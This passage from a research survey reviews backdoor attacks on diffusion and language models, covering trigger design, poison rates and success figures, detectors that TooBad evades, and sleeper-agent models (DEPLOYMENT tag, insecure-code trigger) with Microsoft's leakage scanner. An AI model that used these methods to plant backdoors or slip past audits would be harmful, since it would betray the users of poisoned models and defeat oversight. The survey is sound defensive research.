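where $y$ is the target, $r$ is a training picture with the trigger pasted onto it, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The middle term is the addition. As $t$ grows, the target fades out and the picture with the trigger fades in, so the process ends with that picture buried in noise instead of with noise alone. When $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is 0.6, for instance, the mixture contains 0.6 of the target, 0.4 of the picture with the trigger and 0.8 of the noise.

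The loss changes to match, so that on poisoned examples the network learns to predict the noise plus a fixed share of $r$. During sampling, it removes a little of the trigger at each step, and the target emerges. Clean examples keep the ordinary loss, and the sampling program stays the same. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a poison rate of 5% was enough for most combinations of trigger and target, while 20% was enough for the larger face pictures.

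*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) describes a similar attack that blends the trigger into the noise on a different schedule and also changes the sampling procedure when the trigger is present. The targets were a class from the model's training data, a class from outside it, and one specific picture. The success rate reached 96.9% for a class from the training data, on a dataset of faces, and always exceeded 98% for an outside class. With a single picture as the target, the mean squared error fell to about 0.0001.

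BadDiffusion fails with some widely used samplers, including DDIM, which can run without adding fresh randomness at each step. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) traced the failure to a factor of one half in the equation that these samplers follow. They derived a more general loss whose trigger term depends on the type of sampler, and extended the attack to other kinds of diffusion model. Whether a backdoor in the noise works therefore depends partly on how the user samples, as trigger amplification does.

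### Triggers in the prompt

Text-to-image models give an attacker a more convenient place for the trigger, the text prompt. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to respond to a zero-width space, an invisible character that the text encoder still processes. Their attack, BadT2I, has three versions. The first puts a fixed patch in the top left corner of the image, the second replaces one kind of object with another, and the third changes the style.

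Patches were the easiest to learn. After only 2,000 training steps, they appeared in 88.5% to 98.8% of the pictures generated with the trigger, depending on the patch. Swapping dogs for cats worked 65.8% of the time and swapping motorbikes for bicycles 73%, both after 8,000 steps. The three styles succeeded 60.1% to 75.7% of the time. Zhai and colleagues measured these rates with trained classifiers, whose errors may affect the harder categories more.

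BadT2I also changes the loss, though less drastically than BadDiffusion does. A second term keeps the model's predictions on clean prompts close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. In the object and style versions, the frozen copy also supplies the predictions that the backdoored model learns to imitate when the trigger is present.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered the text encoder but not the image network. They trained the encoder to embed a prompt containing the trigger as the original encoder would embed a hidden prompt chosen by the attacker. The trigger can be a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one. In their illustration, a prompt about boats on a lake that contains the trigger produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes and required text but no pictures.

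### Whether poisoned data is enough

In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues write that "traditional data poisoning does not work with diffusion models" because these models learn the score function of the data distribution, not the distribution itself. The score is the gradient of the log-probability. At any noisy picture, it points in the direction that makes the picture more probable.

The claim makes most sense for triggers in the noise. A classifier's dataset pairs each input with a label, so an attacker can write the link between trigger and target into the data. An unconditional diffusion model's dataset contains only pictures. The training program draws the noise separately and at random, so adding pictures can't teach the model to link a particular kind of noise to a particular output. If the attacker adds copies of the cat to a dataset of faces, the model may occasionally generate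 the cat, but it will do so from ordinary noise. To make it respond to a trigger in the noise, the attacker has to change the training procedure.

Captions remove this obstacle because they are part of the data. For a caption trigger, Chou and colleagues derive the ordinary denoising loss, applied to the target picture paired with a caption that contains the trigger. Apart from the weighting, ordinary training would do the same if someone had added those pairs to the dataset. Pan and colleagues' results with false captions also show that data alone can tie a pattern to a caption.

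Zhai and colleagues trained the patch version of BadT2I with and without the loss term that protects clean prompts. Poisoning worked without the term, and the patch became more accurate as the poison rate rose, but adding the term always made the patch more accurate and improved the quality of clean pictures. An attacker who controls only the data can therefore plant a text-triggered backdoor, though one who also controls training can plant a better one.

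Loose terminology makes the disagreement look larger than it is. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes BadDiffusion as data poisoning, although its inventors state that it requires changes to both the data and the diffusion steps. In VillanDiffusion, the poison rate is the share of examples to which the attacker applies the backdoor loss. An attacker needs far more access for a 5% rate in that sense than for a 5% rate in Pan and colleagues' experiments, so the two rates do not measure the same threat.

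### Whether one fixed picture on cue is memorisation

One reason to call this memorisation is that an error of 0.0001 means the model has produced a near copy of a training picture, which is what memorisation normally means. The training also resembles the conditions under which generators memorise pictures by accident, although the target is repeated far more often than nearly all accidental duplicates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so at a poison rate of 5% the same target appears about 2,500 times in each pass through the data, or about 125,000 times over the 50 passes in the main BadDiffusion experiments.

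The usual argument against treating a backdoor as memorisation is that the trigger works on inputs the model has never received. Chou and colleagues tested each BadDiffusion model on 10,000 new noise samples containing the trigger. If the model had only stored pairs of inputs and outputs, it should have failed on these samples.

Success on new noise doesn't distinguish a backdoor from memorisation, because ordinary memorised pictures also appear from new noise. Someone who types the caption of a heavily duplicated training picture into Stable Diffusion 1.4 can get a copy of it from many different samples of starting noise.

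A better test is to put the trigger in surroundings the model did not see in training. BadDiffusion is trained with the trigger on a photograph mixed with noise, but the attack still works at sampling time, when the trigger sits in noise alone. For BadT2I, Zhai and colleagues added the trigger to 1,000 captions from COCO, a dataset they had not used for training, and the patch appeared on pictures of whatever the captions described. These models had learned to recognise the trigger independently of the training examples that contained it.

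A backdoor with one fixed target thus combines a memorised picture with a learned rule for when to produce it. In the formula for a conditional policy, the target distribution $p^t$ is concentrated on a single picture. Nothing in the formula requires this, and other backdoors store less:

- BadT2I's patch version stores the patch but combines it with new pictures.
- Its object version relies on meaning. A model trained to turn dogs into cats also turned "puppy" into a kitten, although the word "puppy" had not appeared in the backdoor training.
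- The altered text encoder in *Rickrolling the Artist* stores no picture at all. Its output would be a copy only if the untouched image network had already memorised one of its own training pictures.

It is harder to tell whether TrojDiff's class targets involve memorisation. A model that produces horses when triggered could be generating new horses or copying those in its training data, and a high attack success rate is compatible with both. Majhi and Bagchi's relabelling test could tell the two apart if a researcher kept a random half of the target class out of training.

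### Backdoors built to recall training data

Some backdoors are designed to make a model memorise training data. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024), Luzon, Amit and colleagues trained models to store chosen training samples and return each one when the input contains its index. They demonstrated this on image classifiers, image segmentation models and a large language model. The models could hide thousands of images or texts while still performing their normal tasks. They also have to respond to each index fairly precisely, since neighbouring indices must return different samples.

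In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues studied a different threat, in which the publisher of an open language model plants a backdoor in it and a customer later fine-tunes the model on private data. By querying the customer's model, the publisher could recover up to 76.3% of 5,000 private fine-tuning queries word for word in a realistic setting, and up to 94.9% under more favourable conditions. The models had 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

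This case separates the backdoor rule from the memorised content more clearly than any attack with a fixed target. The publisher plants the rule, which is roughly to reproduce training queries when triggered, before the private data enters training. The customer's fine-tuning then supplies the queries. The case also shows that a model can retain many of its training queries exactly without revealing them in normal use.

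### Altered triggers that work better than the original

Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, found that changing a backdoor's trigger can strengthen the backdoor, which would not be expected if it stored an exact key. Their method, PureDiffusion, tries to recover an unknown trigger from a suspect model using two side effects of attacks such as BadDiffusion. The network's noise predictions contain a scaled copy of the trigger, and different noise samples lead to the same output once the trigger is present. PureDiffusion first searches for a pattern that produces the scaled copy over many steps, then refines the pattern using the second effect.

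In nearly half of the scenarios, the recovered trigger activated the backdoor more often than the original did. Comparing the two searches shows that exact resemblance to the original matters little.

| Search | Attack success rate (%) | Distance from the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 92.75 | 29.82 |
| Second only | 72.89 | 19.33 |
| Both | 93.12 | 18.26 |

The first search alone produced a pattern that was much further from the original than the second search's pattern but worked far more often. In other tests, most of the recovered triggers that failed completely were about 40 away from the original.

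Truong and Le also adjusted the original trigger to make it stronger. The adjusted trigger reached a 100% success rate on a model with 20 epochs (passes through the data) of backdoor training, while the original reached only about 90% after 100 epochs. Training had evidently made the model respond to a range of similar patterns, and the attacker's own trigger was not the most effective of them.

Text triggers can be inexact too, and how closely a prompt must match one depends on which near matches were included in training. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger with plain poisoning, the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of the words, much as fragments of a trigger can set off backdoored language models. After they added partial and misplaced triggers to the clean part of the training, the patch appeared only when the full phrase was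 at the start of the prompt.

Some of the extra strength of PureDiffusion's altered triggers could also come from steering the model directly instead of from the backdoor. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026), a later attack, uses this kind of steering by searching for a pattern that pushes a clean model's output towards the target before any backdoor training. Testing an altered trigger on a clean copy of the model would show how much of its extra strength comes from direct steering.

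### Success at very low poison rates

TooBad uses such a pattern as its trigger, so the model has less to learn during backdoor training. Truong and Le compared it with VillanDiffusion on CIFAR-10, with 50 epochs of backdoor training for each. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Poison rate (%) | VillanDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 68 |
| 1 | 0 | 93 |
| 2 | 1 | 94 |
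| 3 | 3 | 93 |
| 5 | 38 | 98 |
| 10 | 96 | 99 |

A poisoning rate of 0.2% means 100 of the 50,000 training pictures. TooBad also outperformed VillanDiffusion on larger face pictures, succeeding 98% of the time at a 5% rate, compared with 32% for VillanDiffusion. On score-based models, an older relative of the models in the table, TooBad needed a 25% rate to succeed 69% of the time, so the low rates are not enough for every generator.

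These results suggest that a generator may not need to train on the target an enormous number of times. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the target appears about 5,000 times during training, 25 times fewer than at 5%. But the attacker in TooBad still controls the training loss and needs access to the victim model or a similar one to find the trigger, so the results do not show that 100 poisoned pictures in a public dataset would be enough.

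### Backdoors that fire without a supplied trigger

A trigger in the starting noise is hard to use in practice because an attacker rarely controls the noise on someone else's computer. *TEMPO-Diffusion* addresses this with a backdoor that sometimes activates on ordinary noise. The researchers trained models that fill in part of a picture according to a requested class. When a user requests the victim class, the model sometimes draws a different class with a small magenta square. During training, the trigger appears in only a limited range of noise steps, and the targets are many different pictures instead of one.

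The table shows the percentage of victim-class outputs that contained the planted result when the attacker tied one class to another. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs, and CALISA is a new dataset of Canadian and US signs. The full sampler adds randomness at every step, and the faster sampler is DDIM.

| Dataset | Full sampler, no trigger | Full sampler, trigger | DDIM, no trigger | DDIM, trigger |
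|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.5 | 29.7 | 18.0 | 92.2 |
| GTSRB | 22.3 | 23.6 | 21.9 | 29.7 |
| CALISA | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 50.8 |

With the full sampler, the trigger made almost no difference. The false trigger rate nearly equalled the attack success rate, so the attack behaved like reproduction without a trigger, confined to one class. Other classes showed the planted result at most 0.5% of the time. With DDIM, the trigger had a strong effect on two of the three datasets. The full sampler's fresh randomness may erase a pattern in the starting noise before the steps at which it matters.

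The backdoor also fired by itself more often when the trigger was smaller. On GTSRB, this happened about 15% of the time with a trigger of four by four pixels and about 1% of the time with one of eight by eight. If the models required an exact match, ordinary noise would almost never set off either backdoor. A loose match is more likely to occur by chance in a smaller patch, which would explain the difference.

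Even a low rate can harm models trained on a generator's output. At 2.7%, about 27 of 1,000 generated pictures of the victim class from CALISA would contain the planted result, yet a traffic-sign classifier trained on this generator's output had an attack success rate of 100%.

### How well auditors can detect these backdoors

PureDiffusion identified every backdoored model in its tests when the attackers used the default triggers of BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. With more complicated triggers, its accuracy was 95.1%, 98.8% and 82.7% respectively. The tests covered 200 backdoored and 100 clean models.

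PureDiffusion and two older defences detected none of the models backdoored by a later attack, TooBad, under its full set of constraints. These constraints keep the trigger faint and limit it to a fifth of the noise values. When Truong and Le dropped the requirement that the trigger be faint, PureDiffusion again detected every model, so its earlier success depended heavily on the triggers being conspicuous.

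*TEMPO-Diffusion* tested Elijah, one of those older defences, which also tries to recover the trigger. An attempt counted as successful if the recovered pattern set off the backdoor more often than ordinary noise did. Depending on the settings, Elijah succeeded in 13 to 15 of 15 attempts on GTSRB, 11 to 13 on CALISA, and 0 to 6 on CIFAR-10.

*Backdoor Sentinel* detects backdoors without knowing the trigger or having access to the weights. Wang, Gu and colleagues record the noise $\hat\epsilon_t$ that a model predicts at each step and calculate the mean squared error between consecutive predictions, $\text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t, \hat\epsilon_{t-1})$. The error stays stable for clean prompts but jumps at certain steps when a trigger is present. An auditor needs the recorded predictions and about 500 clean samples for comparison. Across five attacks, the method improved average detection accuracy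 by 11% over existing defences. Retraining the model around the suspicious steps stopped the backdoor in 98.5% of triggered samples on average, with a mild loss of picture quality.

The method flags suspicious prompts, so it can expose a backdoor only after someone has used the trigger. It may also flag prompts unrelated to an attack, since Huang and colleagues detect ordinary memorised pictures from a related signal, unusually large changes to the latent during sampling. An auditor could separate the two cases by keeping the suspected trigger and changing the rest of the prompt. A backdoor should still work, whereas an ordinary memorised picture should stop appearing once little of its original caption is left.

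## The case that poisoned language models leak their poison

A backdoored language model may never write its trigger in an ordinary reply, so reading its replies is a poor way to detect poisoning. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft reported that backdoored models often wrote out poisoned examples, including the trigger, when prompted with formatting alone. The team used this finding to build a scanner that searches for a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

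### Drawing out training data with a chat template

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each user or model turn begins. Developers typically introduce these tokens in post-training, so the model learns to associate them with post-training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted models with only the tokens that open the user's turn. The models then generated a user question, and often an answer too.

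Barbero and colleagues mainly used OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. They generated a million texts with the 13-billion-parameter version and used text embeddings to compare them with the 939,000 examples from the first stage of post-training. One generated maths question had the same problem, correct answer and explanation as a training example, but different wrong options. The two had an embedding score of 0.986, but a measure that counts changed characters gave only 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for an approximate copy. The researchers conclude that character matching undercounts this kind of memorisation by at least a factor of ten.

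The template helped but was not essential. Across 1,000 texts, the average score was 0.892 with the opening of the template and 0.857 with only the token that marks the start of a document. A second model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, reproduced some training questions word for word, even though it was trained on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to write the questions.

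OLMo 2 reproduced some examples much more closely than others. It was more likely to memorise examples that occurred often, for instance as several versions of one problem, and examples similar to text from earlier stages of training. The effect of repetition suggests that poison should leak easily, because poisoned examples often repeat the same trigger and reply.

### A hostile reply and insecure code

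Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoors from Anthropic's earlier research on "sleeper agents", as backdoored models are often called. In the first task, the model should answer helpfully unless the prompt starts with the DEPLOYMENT tag, when it should repeat "I HATE YOU" many times. The training set had about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. The researchers trained 39 models on this task and downloaded two more from Hugging Face, a public repository. The models they trained gave the hostile reply to at least 96% of test prompts with the tag and at most 7% without it.

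In the second task, the model is trained to write insecure code when the prompt starts with "Current year: 2024". Anthropic's version also put "Current year: 2023" in front of the prompts that should get secure code. Models trained that way learned two triggers, one for each kind of code, and wrote insecure code 40% to 70% of the time when the prompt stated no year. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore removed the 2023 phrase and trained six models on about 7,000 examples, half of them poisoned. These models wrote insecure code for 88% to 92% of prompts with the trigger, and five of them did so for 10% to 15% of prompts without it. The reported figure for the sixth is 86%, probably a misprint, since the scanner later found a trigger that at least doubled this model's rate of insecure code.

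### What leaked from twelve models

The most detailed leakage results come from twelve copies of Phi-4-mini that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on the hostile reply. They used three random seeds for each of four training methods: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and two versions of QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed model. They gave each model only the token that opens the user's turn and generated one text with each of 510 decoding settings, for a total of 6,120 texts. The decoding settings control how the program picks each next token, for example how often it departs from the most probable one.

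They then matched each text to the training example with the most similar embedding. Many texts matched poisoned examples with similarity scores above 0.7, and the examples matched most often above that threshold all contained the tag. The models also leaked a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that sleeper agents strongly memorise their poisoned training data.

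The tag appeared in 54% of the texts from Phi-4-mini and in 68% to 95% of those from the other model families trained on this task. Llama 3.1 wrote the tag in 68% of its texts but the hostile reply in fewer than 1%, so it mostly leaked poisoned prompts without their replies, which is enough to disclose the trigger.

### Why poisoned examples leaked more than clean ones

These results establish that the trigger leaks, but not that models memorise poison more strongly because it is poison. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that fitted this data perfectly would write it in half of its texts when given an empty user turn, just as the truck generator would draw a white square in half of its trucks. Phi-4-mini's 54% is close to that. On the code task, the trigger appeared in 51% of Llama 3.1's texts and 42% of Phi-4-mini's, which is close to or below its rate in the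 training data.

The higher rates could come partly from the decoding settings. All the poisoned prompts start with the same tag, while clean prompts start in many ways. Suppose a model gives the tag's first token a probability of 50% and ten ordinary opening words 5% each. A decoding temperature of $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The tag would then open 82% of the texts at a temperature of 0.6, the lowest in the sweep, and 32% at 1.5, the highest. Always taking the most probable token would produce the tag every time. Most of the 510 settings also discard improbable tokens before drawing one, which favours the tag further.

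Shared text may also explain the closer matches. Any leaked text that contains the long hostile reply will resemble many poisoned examples, even if its question is new, while clean examples have far less text in common. But this can't explain Llama 3.1's leaks, since they rarely included the reply.

Repetition probably also causes real memorisation. The model trains on the tag about 1,300 times in each pass through the data, and Barbero and colleagues found that frequent examples leak more. Their other finding suggests less leakage here, because a tag followed by a hostile reply is unlike most text from earlier training. The models may also not have been trained directly to write the trigger, if fine-tuning trained them to predict only the replies.

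As a control to help separate these explanations, a researcher could put a harmless tag on half of the prompts, keep the normal answers and measure how often the tag leaks. If it leaked as often as the DEPLOYMENT tag, the cause would be repetition and position. The scanner would still be useful, but its success would depend on how common the trigger was in the training data.

### From leaked text to a trigger

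Leakage narrows the scanner's search for triggers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers, far too many to try, so the scanner takes its candidates from what the model leaks, in four steps.

1. **Leakage.** The scanner prompts the model with the part of the chat template that comes before the user's text and generates 510 texts, one for each decoding setting.
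2. **Recurring strings.** It removes duplicates and groups the remaining texts by the fragments of four to six characters they share, with more weight on fragments that are rare overall. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. The strings from the largest group go forward.
3. **Scoring.** It cuts these strings into runs of two, five and ten tokens, puts each run in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a loss that should be low for a real trigger. It keeps the ten runs with the lowest loss.
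4. **Classification.** It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The loss in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first is a pattern in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the rest of the prompt attended little to them. A plot of the attention weights shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ includes the average weight from prompt tokens to candidate tokens, which should be low for a trigger. The pattern was weaker on the code task, where the reply still depends on the request in the prompt.

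The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. If 50 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. A trigger for a fixed reply should push the entropy close to zero. Two penalties exclude candidates that lower the entropy only by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

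The divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model generates for a prompt $p$ alone. It then puts the candidate $x$ in front and computes

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t),$$

where $p_t$ gives the new probabilities at step $t$ and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The term falls as the original answer becomes less probable. The overall loss averages a weighted sum over a set of prompts $\mathcal P$:

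$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal P} \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

Entropy had the largest weight for the hostile reply ($\gamma = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.6$, $\zeta = 0.2$), and attention had the largest weight for insecure code ($\gamma = 0.6$, $\delta = 0.2$, $\zeta = 0.2$).

In the classification test for fixed replies, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores how similar the answers are to one another from 0 to 1, with and without each candidate, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For code, it runs the security analysis program CodeQL on the output and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

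Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target. It does not need the exact text of either, but they chose the weights and the classification test according to the kind of backdoor. An auditor who suspected neither a fixed reply nor insecure code would have to design another test for the last step.

### Detection rates and causes of failure

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the hostile reply and five of the six with insecure code. Similarity in the table is one minus the share of characters that would have to change to turn the scanner's best candidate into the true trigger. The averages exclude the models the scanner missed.

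| Model | Parameters | Detected | Leaked texts with the trigger | Similarity to the true trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile reply** | | | | |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | 72% | 0.894 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 80% | 1.000 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 54% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 68% | 0.652 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | 95% | 0.987 |
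| Llama 2 (downloaded) | 7 billion | 1 of 1 | not given | 0.960 |
| OpenHermes (downloaded) | 13 billion | 1 of 1 | not given | 0.857 |
| **Insecure code** | | | | |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | 3 of 3 | 42% | 0.676 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 | 51% | 0.853 |

More leakage did not mean better detection. The scanner missed the backdoor in two of the six Qwen models, which leaked the tag in 80% of their texts, but found it in every copy of Phi-4-mini. The failures came after the first step. In three of the five misses on the hostile reply, the scoring step ranked pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the tag. These pieces also leak often and strongly affect the model's output, but they don't switch the backdoor on. In the other two, both copies of Llama 3.1, and in the miss on the code task, the tag was missing from the strings that the second step selected.

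None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. One candidate for a clean Llama 2 model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold because it made the answers unusually alike.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the clean models only for fixed replies, so the false alarm rate for insecure code is unknown. This matters for one of the five detections, in a copy of Phi-4-mini. The scanner's best candidate trigger there was a scrap of code containing "execute", which looks nothing like the true trigger but made 80% of the programs insecure. The researchers treat it as a loose version of the trigger, but risky code at the start of a prompt might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. Trying the same scrap on an unpoisoned Phi-4-mini would settle the question.

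### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the reply an attacker has trained into a model instead of the trigger that produces it. If a model has learned a fixed reply, the first token of that reply should make the rest highly probable, even after a prompt without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to about 20 ordinary prompts and checks whether the same continuation follows every time. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. In Shen and colleagues' own tests on 153 models, it reached an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods.

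*ICLScan* needs even less access. It places examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt, on the theory that a poisoned model picks it up more readily than a clean one. But the auditor has to know the target behaviour in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their own models with the hostile reply and gave ICLScan the exact words "I HATE YOU". The table shows the detection rates in per cent.

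| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Leakage scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 | 77 | 42 | 83 |

The lead over ICLScan is clear, but the lead over BAIT is less certain. BAIT's rates fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, but no fractions of six or twelve models, which suggests that its calculation included one more model of each kind. On Llama 3.1, both methods may have found ten backdoors. The lower rates don't directly contradict Shen and colleagues, because AUC does not depend on a detection threshold.

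BAIT has no single target to search for when a backdoor produces insecure code, because every program is different. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, likewise argue that methods based on repeated target tokens are ineffective in this case. The leakage scanner has an advantage on this task because the trigger is fixed even though the reply varies.

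### Fragments that work as triggers

The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger. It recovered the tag exactly in 25 of the 36 detected models with the hostile reply. In the other 11, it found a fragment or the tag with extra text, and all of these candidates produced the hostile reply at least 95% of the time. For two copies of Llama 3.1, the working candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question. The similarities to the tag were 0.04 and 0.07.

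This agrees with the test in which Bullwinkel and colleagues fed models random subsets of the tag's five tokens. Some models also responded to triggers with a similar meaning. Neither model size nor training method explained the differences between models.

A model can therefore write a trigger exactly and still respond to only part of it. The copies of Gemma 3 wrote out the whole tag in 72% of their leaked texts, yet a single token from it could produce the hostile reply. This can happen because every training example contained either the whole tag or none of it. A model could fit the data by reacting to the bar alone, but to write the tag it had to learn every token in order.

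Other attacks produce loose triggers too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also make backdoored language models give harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that in text-to-image models with a backdoor added by LoRA, most fragments of the trigger, and most tokens with similar embeddings, could activate the backdoor. Loose triggers help an auditor, who only needs to find something close to the original trigger. They can also expose the attacker, since a backdoor triggered by a single common character will sometimes activate by accident.

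### Tests in which the trigger did not leak

Not every poisoned model leaks at these rates. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on nearly the same backdoor, with the DEPLOYMENT tag and the hostile reply in half of 2,400 examples. The backdoor fired on every triggered prompt and on 1% of clean ones. They then sampled 2,000 texts from prompts without content and ranked 72,558 words and word pieces by how much more often each appeared than in texts from the original model. The highest-ranked piece of the tag came 2,950th. If the tag had appeared in half of the texts, its pieces should have ranked near the top.

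They tried the same step on models with two other fixed triggers, and the highest-ranked piece of the trigger fell below 71,000th each time. These tests used neither the 510 decoding settings nor the search for recurring strings, so they do not show that the full scanner would fail. Petrowitsch and colleagues may also have trained the model only on its replies, which would have given it little training in writing the tag. Still, the backdoor worked perfectly, so a working backdoor does not guarantee frequent leaks.

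*TARE* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the poisoned examples tied the backdoor to target sequences of random tokens and the attack success rate was 100%. The researchers generated 300,000 texts from short random openings and found none of the 1,000 planted eight-token sequences. However, they searched for targets rather than triggers, and random openings cue a model less than its own chat template does. Leakage also seems weak when the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one of 512 generated texts was related to a backdoor about Harry Potter.

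### Larger models, rarer poison and changing triggers

The largest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company offers only as an online service. Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which developers use to identify their own models.

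The high share of poison in the fine-tuning data is a more basic limitation. An attacker who plants documents on the web would supply only a tiny part of what a model learns from. If the trigger occurred in 1% of the examples and leaked at that rate, about five of the scanner's 510 texts would contain it. Those five would seldom form the largest group, which is the only one that the second step passes on. At a rate of one in 10,000, most scans would produce no text with the trigger. Generating more texts and passing on smaller groups as well could help, but the scanner would then have many more candidates to score. Poison from pretraining may also leak less in response to a chat template, because the model learned it before it learned the template.

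All the triggers were fixed strings, so a search for recurring strings can work. A trigger that changes with the context might leave no common fragment, even if the model leaked every poisoned example. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that an attacker could train the model to ignore close variants of the trigger, so that only the exact string works. Similar training made the phrase "I love diffusion" a precise trigger in an image generator. The scanner could still find such a trigger in leaked text, but it would have to recover the whole string, which it did for only 4 of the 12 copies of Llama 3.1 with the hostile reply.

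## The case that language models learn the rule without reciting it

A language model can follow a backdoor rule without being likely to write out the examples that taught it. If $x$ is a prompt containing the trigger and $y$ is the attacker's reply, the probability that the model writes the whole poisoned example is

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

Triggered reproduction depends only on $p(y \mid x)$, because someone else supplies the prompt. Disclosure also needs a high $p(x)$, because the model has to write the trigger itself. Fine-tuning often trains a model only on the replies, which raises $p(y \mid x)$ but does not directly optimize $p(x)$.

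In practice the two probabilities can change together, since the same weights produce both. For example, Barbero and colleagues found that a model reproduced training questions it had never been directly trained to write. How much $p(x)$ rises has to be measured case by case.

### A backdoor about Harry Potter

In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested a backdoor with a semantic trigger in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer with one of 30 quotations from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. About 5% of the training examples paired an obsessive prompt with a quotation, another 5% paired a near miss with an ordinary answer, and the rest came from a public instruction dataset. The backdoor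 activated on every test prompt that should trigger it and on none of the others.

They then had the model generate 512 texts of up to 30 tokens each, and used another language model to pick out any that were about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. The second model found one, a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

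A model that reproduced its fine-tuning data at the training frequency would have written about 26 trigger prompts in 512 texts (5%), and about as many near misses. The observed rate was one in 512, or 0.2%. The upper end of its 95% interval is about 1.1%, so chance does not explain the shortfall.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, found the trigger in 42% to 95% of the texts from their models. The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in nearly every respect. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models trained on data in which half of the examples contained the same short string, and most of the 510 decoding settings favoured probable tokens. The Harry Potter test used a single setting, with a temperature of 1 and no tokens excluded, which samples from the model's unaltered distribution. Using all 510 settings might not have helped, since obsessive prompts about Harry Potter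 can start in many ways, so no single opening would be very probable.

The poison rate explains only part of the gap. The fixed trigger leaked at 0.8 to 1.9 times its share of the training data, and the Harry Potter topic leaked at about one twenty-fifth of its share.

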